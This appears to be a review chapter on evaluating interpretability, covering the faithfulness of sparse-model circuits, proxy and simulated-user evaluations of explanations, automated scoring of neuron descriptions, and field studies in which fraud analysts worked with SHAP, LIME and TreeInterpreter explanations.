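A circuit can be small and do its task well without matching what the full model does. Such a circuit is unfaithful, and a reader who understands it perfectly has learned something false about the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories and found several such circuits.

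Drori first confirmed most of the result about size, measuring circuits by their nodes instead of their edges. In two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same error. In the third task, which was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran four checks on whether they were faithful.

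**A nonsense task.** In the ordinary version of one task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, so that a correct sentence would read "when leo went to the woods, is". Training on stories would not teach a model this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour did score better on size than the invented one. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who knew only its size and accuracy could mistake it for a discovery about the model.

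In the full model, one part of an attention layer picks out the name in the sentence and copies information from it. In the pruned circuit, the same part copies equally from every token. The circuit still gets the right answer because the only nodes left to copy from are ones that respond to names, but it leaves out how the full model finds the name.

Nodes can behave differently in a pruned circuit than in the full model. One node in a pruned circuit was negative on female names and near zero otherwise, but in the full model it was positive on male names. Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. Labelling these nodes by their behaviour in the circuit would give a clear but wrong account of what they do in the full model.

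**Different behaviour on new inputs.** In another task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. Two rules work on all of them:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that does not match the second name.

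The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target error. Many of these circuits followed only the second rule and failed on same-gender sentences.

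Part of the problem comes from normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales its signals to a standard size. Suppose 100 nodes each push the answer slightly towards "she". If pruning leaves only five of them, their combined push is 20 times weaker. But pruning also removes most other signals, so rescaling enlarges those that remain, and five nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's level, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. With this change, circuits from a larger model behaved better on same-gender sentences, but those from a smaller model behaved worse, so it is not a complete remedy.

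Drori's preference for small circuits may have made the circuits less accurate as explanations. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even though they required about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method. A better pruning method might still find smaller circuits in sparse models, so the results do not show that training with sparse weights is a mistake. They also do not show that the circuits Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand are wrong, since the models, the tasks and the method of switching off nodes were all different. The failures on long lists occurred in the full model, which is good evidence that the bracket circuit captures something real about the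 model.

But the original checks do not rule out Drori's problem in the other circuits. Switching off a circuit can show that the model needs its nodes without showing that they do the same job in the isolated circuit as in the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. One part of this standard is that researchers must be able to give a node they call irrelevant any value it takes on real text, not only its average, without affecting the result.

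### How a preference for simplicity can create a false mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows the conflict in a case where the right answer is known. The original network converts each number in a list to its absolute value, so −3 becomes 3, and it treats every number separately. Olah trained a replacement, called a transcoder, to give the same outputs while using as few features at a time as possible. Researchers use transcoders to make the layers of large models easier to analyse.

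When trained on varied inputs, the replacement learned the original mechanism. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The replacement now learned a feature just for that input. Using one feature instead of three improved its simplicity score, but the original network has no such feature and handles that input like any other.

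The effect occurred only with both the repeated input and the pressure to use few features. Olah largely removed it by also penalising the replacement when small changes in the input affected its output differently from the original's. He describes the results as preliminary, and a toy network gives little evidence of how often this happens in real ones. The results do show that training a replacement for simplicity can add a mechanism the original never had, as well as omit parts of an existing one.

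### Counting weights or counting nodes

Gao and colleagues counted edges, while Drori counted nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that whether a model looks simpler can depend on which of the two is counted.

Zhang studied vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes such as "American alligator". Zhang took trained models, deleted 70% or 90% of their weights, and retrained them briefly to recover some accuracy, instead of training sparse models from scratch. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about whether a photograph belonged to that class.

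The method avoids two of the problems Drori found. The circuit has to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. A limit on rescaling also stops a few nodes from standing in for many. Zhang compared circuits only at matched fidelity, meaning they agreed with their own models equally well, because otherwise a circuit could be smaller just because it was a worse copy.

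These are the averages for the main model, with the versions that Zhang retrained on labelled photographs:

| Weights deleted | Circuit's share of all nodes | Circuit's share of the remaining weights | Circuit's weights as a share of the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| 70% | 15.8% | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 15.8% | 24.9% | 2.5% |

The circuits shrank by factors of about 3 and 9 when measured in weights, but they had no fewer nodes. The last column shows why. Deleting 70% of a model's weights leaves about a third of them, and deleting 90% leaves a tenth, so nearly any fixed group of nodes would lose about the same share of its weights. For example, if ten nodes each connect to the same ten others, deleting 90% of the 100 connections leaves 10, but a reader still has to understand 20 nodes.

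In the main comparison, the circuits had slightly more nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points across four versions of the model. The evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence that the circuits did not shrink. In one alternative test, Zhang gave the switched-off nodes values from other photographs instead of averages, and a model with 90% of its weights deleted showed no clear difference from the original. Without the limit on rescaling, circuits from models with deleted weights could look smaller.

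Zhang also tested whether the circuits contained the weights the model needs to recognize each class. Deleting 70% of the model's weights without retraining cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the model gave to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. These circuits came from the original models and contained thousands of nodes, so a circuit can capture what matters for a decision and still be too large to read.

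These findings do not contradict Gao and colleagues' results, because deleting weights from a finished model differs from training it with few weights. Zhang suggests that a model can organise itself around sparse connections only if it has them during training. But the comparison affects how to read the 16-fold difference. In a dense model, nearly all the nodes that could be connected are, so its circuits would have more edges even with the same number of nodes. Drori's results, which count nodes, suggest that sparse training has an advantage beyond this difference in edges, at least on some tasks.

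A count of nodes can also make a circuit look simpler than it is. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, discuss a method that explains a prediction with few nodes but a great many connections, because each node connects to almost everything around it. Yan and colleagues instead rewrite the weights of an existing dense model as two sparse tables and report counts of both nodes and connections. Their circuits generally needed fewer of each than circuits from rival methods to reach the same performance.

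Counts from different studies may also cover different things. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model in which only eight neurons per MLP layer are active at a time, and found circuits with a median of 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains one prediction on one sentence, and the count leaves out the attention layers. The 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit, by contrast, cover a whole task and include attention channels.

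None of these studies shows whether nodes or connections matter more to a reader. In the alien experiments, new concepts slowed people more than extra lines did, so nodes may be the better count if understanding a node is like learning a new concept. Someone tracing how a signal reaches the output might care more about connections. A tree's questions have readable names, whereas a researcher has to work out what each node in a circuit means, and that may take much longer than following the connections.

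### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can try to explain the parts of a sparse model without pruning, which may mislead. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights over a wide range of text. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues mattered at the words "import" and "from".

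They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed on new text:

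| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The work's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the single-sample results. The ten-sample figures are better evidence because they exclude rules that passed by luck.

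The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules and what kind of rule is allowed. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, far below the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

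These results support sparse training without relying on the pruning method that Drori criticised. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, so a reader could know the rule for every weight in a circuit without knowing how the circuit works.

### Who has read the circuits

In the work on sparse training and pruning, only the researchers themselves interpreted circuits. Gao and colleagues interpreted three of their own, and Drori also interpreted a few. Zhang measured circuits without asking anyone to interpret them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model to write the rules and a calculation to score them. Korznikov and colleagues also relied mainly on a language model to judge their neurons, though they inspected 20 by hand.

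*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool for explaining the parts of a language model and a study of it with outside users. The study collected only the users' opinions after short sessions, and did not test whether they could predict the model's behaviour or find its mistakes.

The long-list errors would be a good way to test whether the bracket circuit helps people who did not discover it predict the model's mistakes. Researchers could show the circuit to some programmers and only examples of the model's output to others, then ask both groups which lists the model will close incorrectly. Repeating this with circuits of different sizes would show whether circuits with fewer edges help more.

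## Easier tasks, ratings and simulated users as substitutes for a real test

It is quicker to ask people for their opinion of an explanation, as the ELIA study did, or to give them an easier task, such as predicting the model's output, than to test whether the explanation helps them do their work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these two substitutes lead to the same conclusions as a test in which people make their own decisions.

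### Judging the fat on a plate of food

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered this question correctly for 18 of the plates. It explained its answers either by showing four other plates it classed as similar, which left participants to work out what the plates had in common, or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake. The AI listed avocado and bacon for a photograph of apples and beets, and it compared churros and chocolate with plates of sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce.

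In the first experiment, a forward-simulation test, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves: 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations got examples for half the plates and ingredients for the other half, so they could compare the two.

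| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct when the AI was right | – | Examples 78%, ingredients 81% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

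People preferred examples in the first experiment and ingredients in the second. But in the second experiment, they caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes when they saw examples. A designer who chose ingredients because people liked and trusted them more would therefore have increased overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

The substitutes agreed with the real test in some ways. People gave higher ratings for trust and helpfulness when the AI gave explanations, and explanations also improved their decisions, from 68% correct to 74%. (People with no AI got 46%.) The forward-simulation test found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation, and people's decisions over all 24 plates didn't differ significantly either. But the forward-simulation test missed the difference on the plates where the AI was wrong, where a human check matters most.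 Even with explanations, people did about as well as if they had copied the AI every time, which would have given 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preference changed because the two tasks required different amounts of effort. People in the first experiment had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, so they may have preferred the easier format. People making their own decisions could skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. The ingredient lists may also have made the AI look more competent.

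A third study with 11 people gives this account some support. They made their own decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. However, attention wasn't the only difference between the two online experiments. They had different participants, only the first group saw the true fat content, and the second group earned $5 instead of $2. The change in preference is more certain than its cause, because Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up.

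### Explanations that are partly wrong

Researchers who want a score without involving people often measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, and assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlling how faithful the explanations were.

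Participants saw a jagged line on a graph and predicted whether an AI would label it A or B. Each line was a random walk with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added somewhere. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. A coloured band showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the right explanation and could shift the band away from it by an exact amount. Each participant had 20 practice lines with feedback, then 20 test lines without it.

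| Overlap between the band and the part that mattered | Correct predictions | People who could name the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Their accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten percentage points or more. They see this as a sign of a threshold below which extra errors in the explanation make no difference. But guessing would be right half the time, and people at 70% were only 4.4 points above that, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how errors affect people who do understand an explanation.

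The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods, so someone choosing a method would most want this comparison settled.

Fully correct explanations helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. A correct band shows where to look, but the participant still has to discover that peaks and valleys matter. Some never did, and described only the coloured areas when asked what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 named the pattern, while 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the band without understanding the rule,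 or may have been unable to put the rule into words.

Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. When the explanations were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. At the other levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. Outside an experiment, users and researchers rarely know how faithful an explanation is, so they can't tell whether the ratings mean anything.

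### Questionnaires that predict performance

People's ratings of a specific ability seem to be a better guide to that ability than their ratings of trust. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire with six statements about whether people feel able to predict a system, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They tried it with 200 people and a system that classified the sentiment of texts. People with higher scores predicted the system more accurately, whereas people who trusted the system more predicted it less accurately.

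However, giving people explanations raised their questionnaire scores without improving their predictions. Making the system behave more randomly made predictions worse but did not lower scores. The questionnaire could help find the users who understand a system best, but using it to judge whether the explanations worked would have led to the wrong conclusion.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) also reports a favourable result for a questionnaire that combines ratings of transparency, usability and how easily people can simulate the system. The combined score correlated with performance as well as trust. The researchers worked out this combination after running their experiment, so it still needs testing on new data.

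### Training a model to take the participant's place

Chen, Johnson and colleagues remove people from the first round of testing altogether. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), they replace the participant with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent. To compare explanations of a model that predicts people's incomes, for example, a researcher would take these steps:

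1. Write a large set of questions containing exactly what a participant would see, such as one person's details and an explanation of the model's output for that person. Record the right answer to each, which in a forward-simulation test is the model's output.
2. Train the agent on some of the questions and answers, much as a study gives people practice with feedback.
3. Test the agent on new questions and record its accuracy.
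4. Repeat this with a new agent for each kind of explanation, and with no explanation, and compare the results.

If the agent does much better with one explanation than another, that explanation contains more of the information needed to answer the question. Chen and colleagues tried the method on three tasks for which they had human results. The results for the first came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowd workers for each option.

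They compared four common kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Anchors gives an if-then rule that is enough to determine the output in most cases. A GAM, like the bike-rental model, adds together separate curves, one for each input.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
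| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether raising one input would raise the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Tell whether the training data contained a fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

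In all three tasks, the explanations that clearly helped the agent also gave the best results for people. The agents' results also showed that the best explanation depends on the task. LIME was far ahead in the second task, but SHAP and GAM were far ahead in the third, where the fault was that some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average age. The researchers also used the agents' results to design the human study. Agents could not reliably detect the fault from ten or fewer cases, so the researchers showed people charts of 1,000 cases instead of running a study that was likely to fail.

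The agent's accuracy does not predict human accuracy. With LIME, an agent reached 92.9% on the second task after only four training examples, while people averaged 69.4% after 15 practice questions. Small differences in the agent's accuracy may not carry over to people either. On the same task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues say their simulations should "inform, not replace" studies with people, and that the agents leave out human factors such as cognitive biases.

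The human results used for comparison were also limited. In all three tasks, people answered questions about the model, as in Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, but didn't make decisions with its help. An agent uses whatever information improves its answers, so its accuracy can't show whether people would ignore an explanation because it takes too much effort to read.

### Language models that describe neurons and check the descriptions

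Language models have too many parts for researchers to explain them all by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 first read passages of text marked with a neuron's activity at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Then, using only the description and some passages, it predicted the neuron's activity at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so a perfect match gives 1.

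OpenAI used forward simulation to score descriptions of single neurons, with a language model as the participant predicting each neuron's activity. It published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people.

Later researchers mostly apply the method to features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a feature is active at words such as "return" and "retreat", and its description mentions words for movement or change that often indicate a reversal. The paper also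 introduced cheaper tests. In detection, the language model uses the description to predict whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones where the feature is active. Scoring 100,000 features by fuzzing would cost about $676 with one open model, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper version of the original method.

Researchers now use these scores as evidence that one model is easier to understand than another. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, report that a language model judged neurons in their sparse transformer with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

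### How well the scores agree with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions of 81 features fitted 700 passages. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for the original method and 0.59 for detection. The people gave an opinion of each description, while the language model had to use it to answer a question.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), people and language models did the same task without a description of the feature. They saw five passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Across 56 features, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with that of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other on a smaller set, so the model matched people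 nearly as closely as the two judges matched each other.

This is good evidence that a language model can replace a person in this task. But the human judges were the researchers, who know what features tend to look like. The choice of language model also matters, since a smaller one had a correlation of only 0.64 with people.

These tasks also don't test what a neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences. The description "full stops" would score well in either case, but someone who wanted to change the model's behaviour would need to know which was true. Paulo and colleagues developed a separate score for how well a description predicts the effect of changing a feature. Features with high fuzzing scores tended to do slightly worse on it.

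The choice of inputs can hide errors too. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most human studies check a description only against the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, and its description is "animals". All its strongest inputs would fit the description, so the study would not reveal that the neuron doesn't respond to cats or horses. If the human judges and the language model are given the same narrow set of inputs, they can agree on a wrong description.

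It is sometimes possible to score well without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such scores. The site cuts each passage around the point where the feature is most active, so that point is usually in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. (Both figures give equal weight to passages where the feature is active and passages where it is inactive.) The stored tests don't record the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule was right 88.0% of the time.

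The language models did not seem to be using this shortcut, though very few items could have revealed it. The descriptions also contained real information. On passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when the model read the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it read descriptions of other features. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best result a rule can achieve on the same items without the description.

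*Jumping Ahead* (2024) scored features from an untrained autoencoder. These features scored much worse than those of trained autoencoders, but their average was still clearly above zero. A positive score is therefore not enough to show that training has found something meaningful.

### What it takes to validate a proxy

A score must be reliable to predict anything about users, meaning that it gives similar results when the measurement is repeated. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of four automated scores by changing the source of the text, the random choice of passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions and their wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. On one model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in the original score, and the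 type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but for three of the four scores, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than roughly what chance would predict.

A reliable proxy still has to predict what users can do. Suppose a bank wants a cheap way to choose explanations for its loan officers. It could calculate the proxy for ten explanations and measure how good the officers' decisions are with each one. The proxy is useful if explanations with better scores also lead to better decisions. Ten explanations would be a much stronger test than two, because a coin toss ranks two explanations correctly half the time. A correlation across individual officers who all see the same explanation would not be enough. Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire correlated with accuracy in this way, but its results still overstated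 how good the explanations were.

The bank should also look separately at cases where the model is wrong. In the food experiment, the two kinds of explanation led to similar accuracy overall, and the important difference appeared only when the AI was wrong. The explanations the bank compares should differ about as much as the ones it will have to choose between, because a proxy that separates very good explanations from terrible ones may not separate two reasonable ones.

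The next step is to see whether the proxy can predict results that the bank did not use when choosing it:

- **New tasks.** The number of features was a good proxy for how well people could predict the apartment-price models, but a poor one for how well they estimated prices.
- **New models.** A score that works for decision trees may fail for neural networks, and one that works for an accurate model may fail for a model that makes more mistakes.
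- **New people.** Results from crowd workers or from the researchers themselves may not hold for loan officers, who know the subject and have less time.

Buçinca and colleagues call for easy-to-run tests that correctly predict what will happen in real use. None of the substitutes above has yet been shown to do this across a broad range of uses. The simulated agents have come closest, with matching results on three different tasks, but only for questions about the model.

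Paulo and colleagues suggest using automated scores as feedback to train the language models that write descriptions. Even if a score had been validated with people beforehand, this training could teach a model to write descriptions that raise the score without helping readers. Anyone who trains on a score would therefore need to test the new descriptions with people again.

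## Fraud analysts at work: testing explanations on the real task

Few studies use application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do their real work with an explanation. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes one such test with three professional fraud analysts who check card payments for an online retailer. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a second test of the same explanation methods with the same analysts, but with a different mix of transactions and a different measure of success. Explanations looked less useful in the second test.

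### What a fraud analyst does

The retailer scores each transaction's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000 using a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. A person could read any one of the trees, but not the whole forest. The system automatically approves most transactions that score below 500 and declines most that score above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, so they mainly see cases that are hard for the model to classify.

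For each transaction, an analyst sees the items, the billing and shipping addresses, the customer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the transaction, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. The retailer judges analysts on the accuracy and speed of their decisions.

### Three ways to explain a score

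Both studies tested feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. They compared three methods:

- **LIME** makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a transaction and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights of this linear model are the explanation.
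- **SHAP** adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. Because the change can depend on which features came before, SHAP averages it over every possible sequence. Both studies used TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees.
- **TreeInterpreter** follows the transaction down each tree. Whenever the estimated risk changes after a question, it credits the change to the feature in that question, and then averages over all the trees.

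Suppose a model estimates a 15% risk of fraud with no information about a transaction. The estimate is 35% given only that the addresses differ, 25% given only that the account is new, and 55% given both. The differing addresses add 20 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, so their SHAP value is the average, 25. The new account adds 10 or 20 points, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full rise of 40 points.

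Analysts saw the six features with the largest contributions, described in plain language. Red marked features that raised the risk, and green marked those that lowered it. All three methods used the same layout, so differences in appearance could not affect the results.

Each of these explanations has six features, so a count of features would score them equally, although their contents differed considerably. In the first study, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common feature appeared in 45.3%. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their features when explaining the same transaction.

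### The first study: faster but less accurate

Jesus and colleagues used 1,300 past transactions from the range that analysts normally review. The retailer already knew which ones were fraudulent, and the researchers chose the sample so that half were. The analysts first worked with the transaction data only, then with the data and the model's score, and finally with an explanation as well. They could approve or decline a transaction, but not escalate it.

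| Information shown | Transactions | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Genuine transactions declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

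The score made the analysts about 15 seconds faster but reduced their accuracy by 11 points, to about the level of guessing. With explanations, they were more accurate than with the score alone, though not significantly, and still less accurate than with only the data. Jesus and colleagues counted p-values below 0.1 as significant. The drop in accuracy from adding the score had a p-value of 0.08, so it would not have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

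The analysts' opinions partly matched the measurements. They liked LIME least, and it was also the slowest of the three methods.

### What the second study changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted the experiment to resemble the analysts' normal work more closely. They used new transactions from the same retailer and made these changes:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent transactions | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
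| Main measure of correctness | Correct decisions and types of error | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

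The share of fraud can change which condition looks best. If 15% of transactions in the first study had been fraudulent and the analysts had still made each type of error at the same rate, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. They would have done better with explanations than with the data alone because they declined fewer genuine transactions with explanations.

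Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the analysts serve the retailer. At the actual rate, someone who approved every transaction would be right 85% of the time without catching any fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the values they chose, it is

loss = (0.8 × value of genuine transactions declined + 3 × value of fraudulent transactions approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine transactions)

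The 4 stands for the sale plus future purchases worth three times as much. Declining a genuine customer has an estimated 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, so the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the transaction's value. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs more because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees and may attract more fraud. The researchers based these values on data and on what the analysts told them, and report that their findings held when they changed the values.

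Suppose two versions of the analysts' screen each lead to one mistake in ten transactions. Each transaction is worth $100 and eight of the ten are genuine, so the possible revenue is 4 × $800 = $3,200.

| | Accuracy | Mistake | Cost | Share of possible revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | 90% | Declines a genuine transaction | 0.8 × $100 = $80 | 2.5% |
| Screen B | 90% | Approves a fraudulent transaction | 3 × $100 = $300 | 9.4% |

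If the fraudulent transaction had been for $500, screen B would have lost 46.9%. Its accuracy would still have been 90%.

### The second study: slower and no more profitable

The results for all 3,500 transactions were:

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 seconds |
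| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 seconds |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 seconds |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 seconds |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 seconds |

This time, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly change the revenue lost. It mainly reduced the number of genuine transactions they declined, a mistake that costs less than approving fraudulent ones.

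None of the three explanation methods significantly improved accuracy or revenue compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per transaction respectively. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition and also the largest loss. Those two differences could be due to chance, but they show that a researcher choosing by accuracy could pick the method that one choosing by revenue would rank last.

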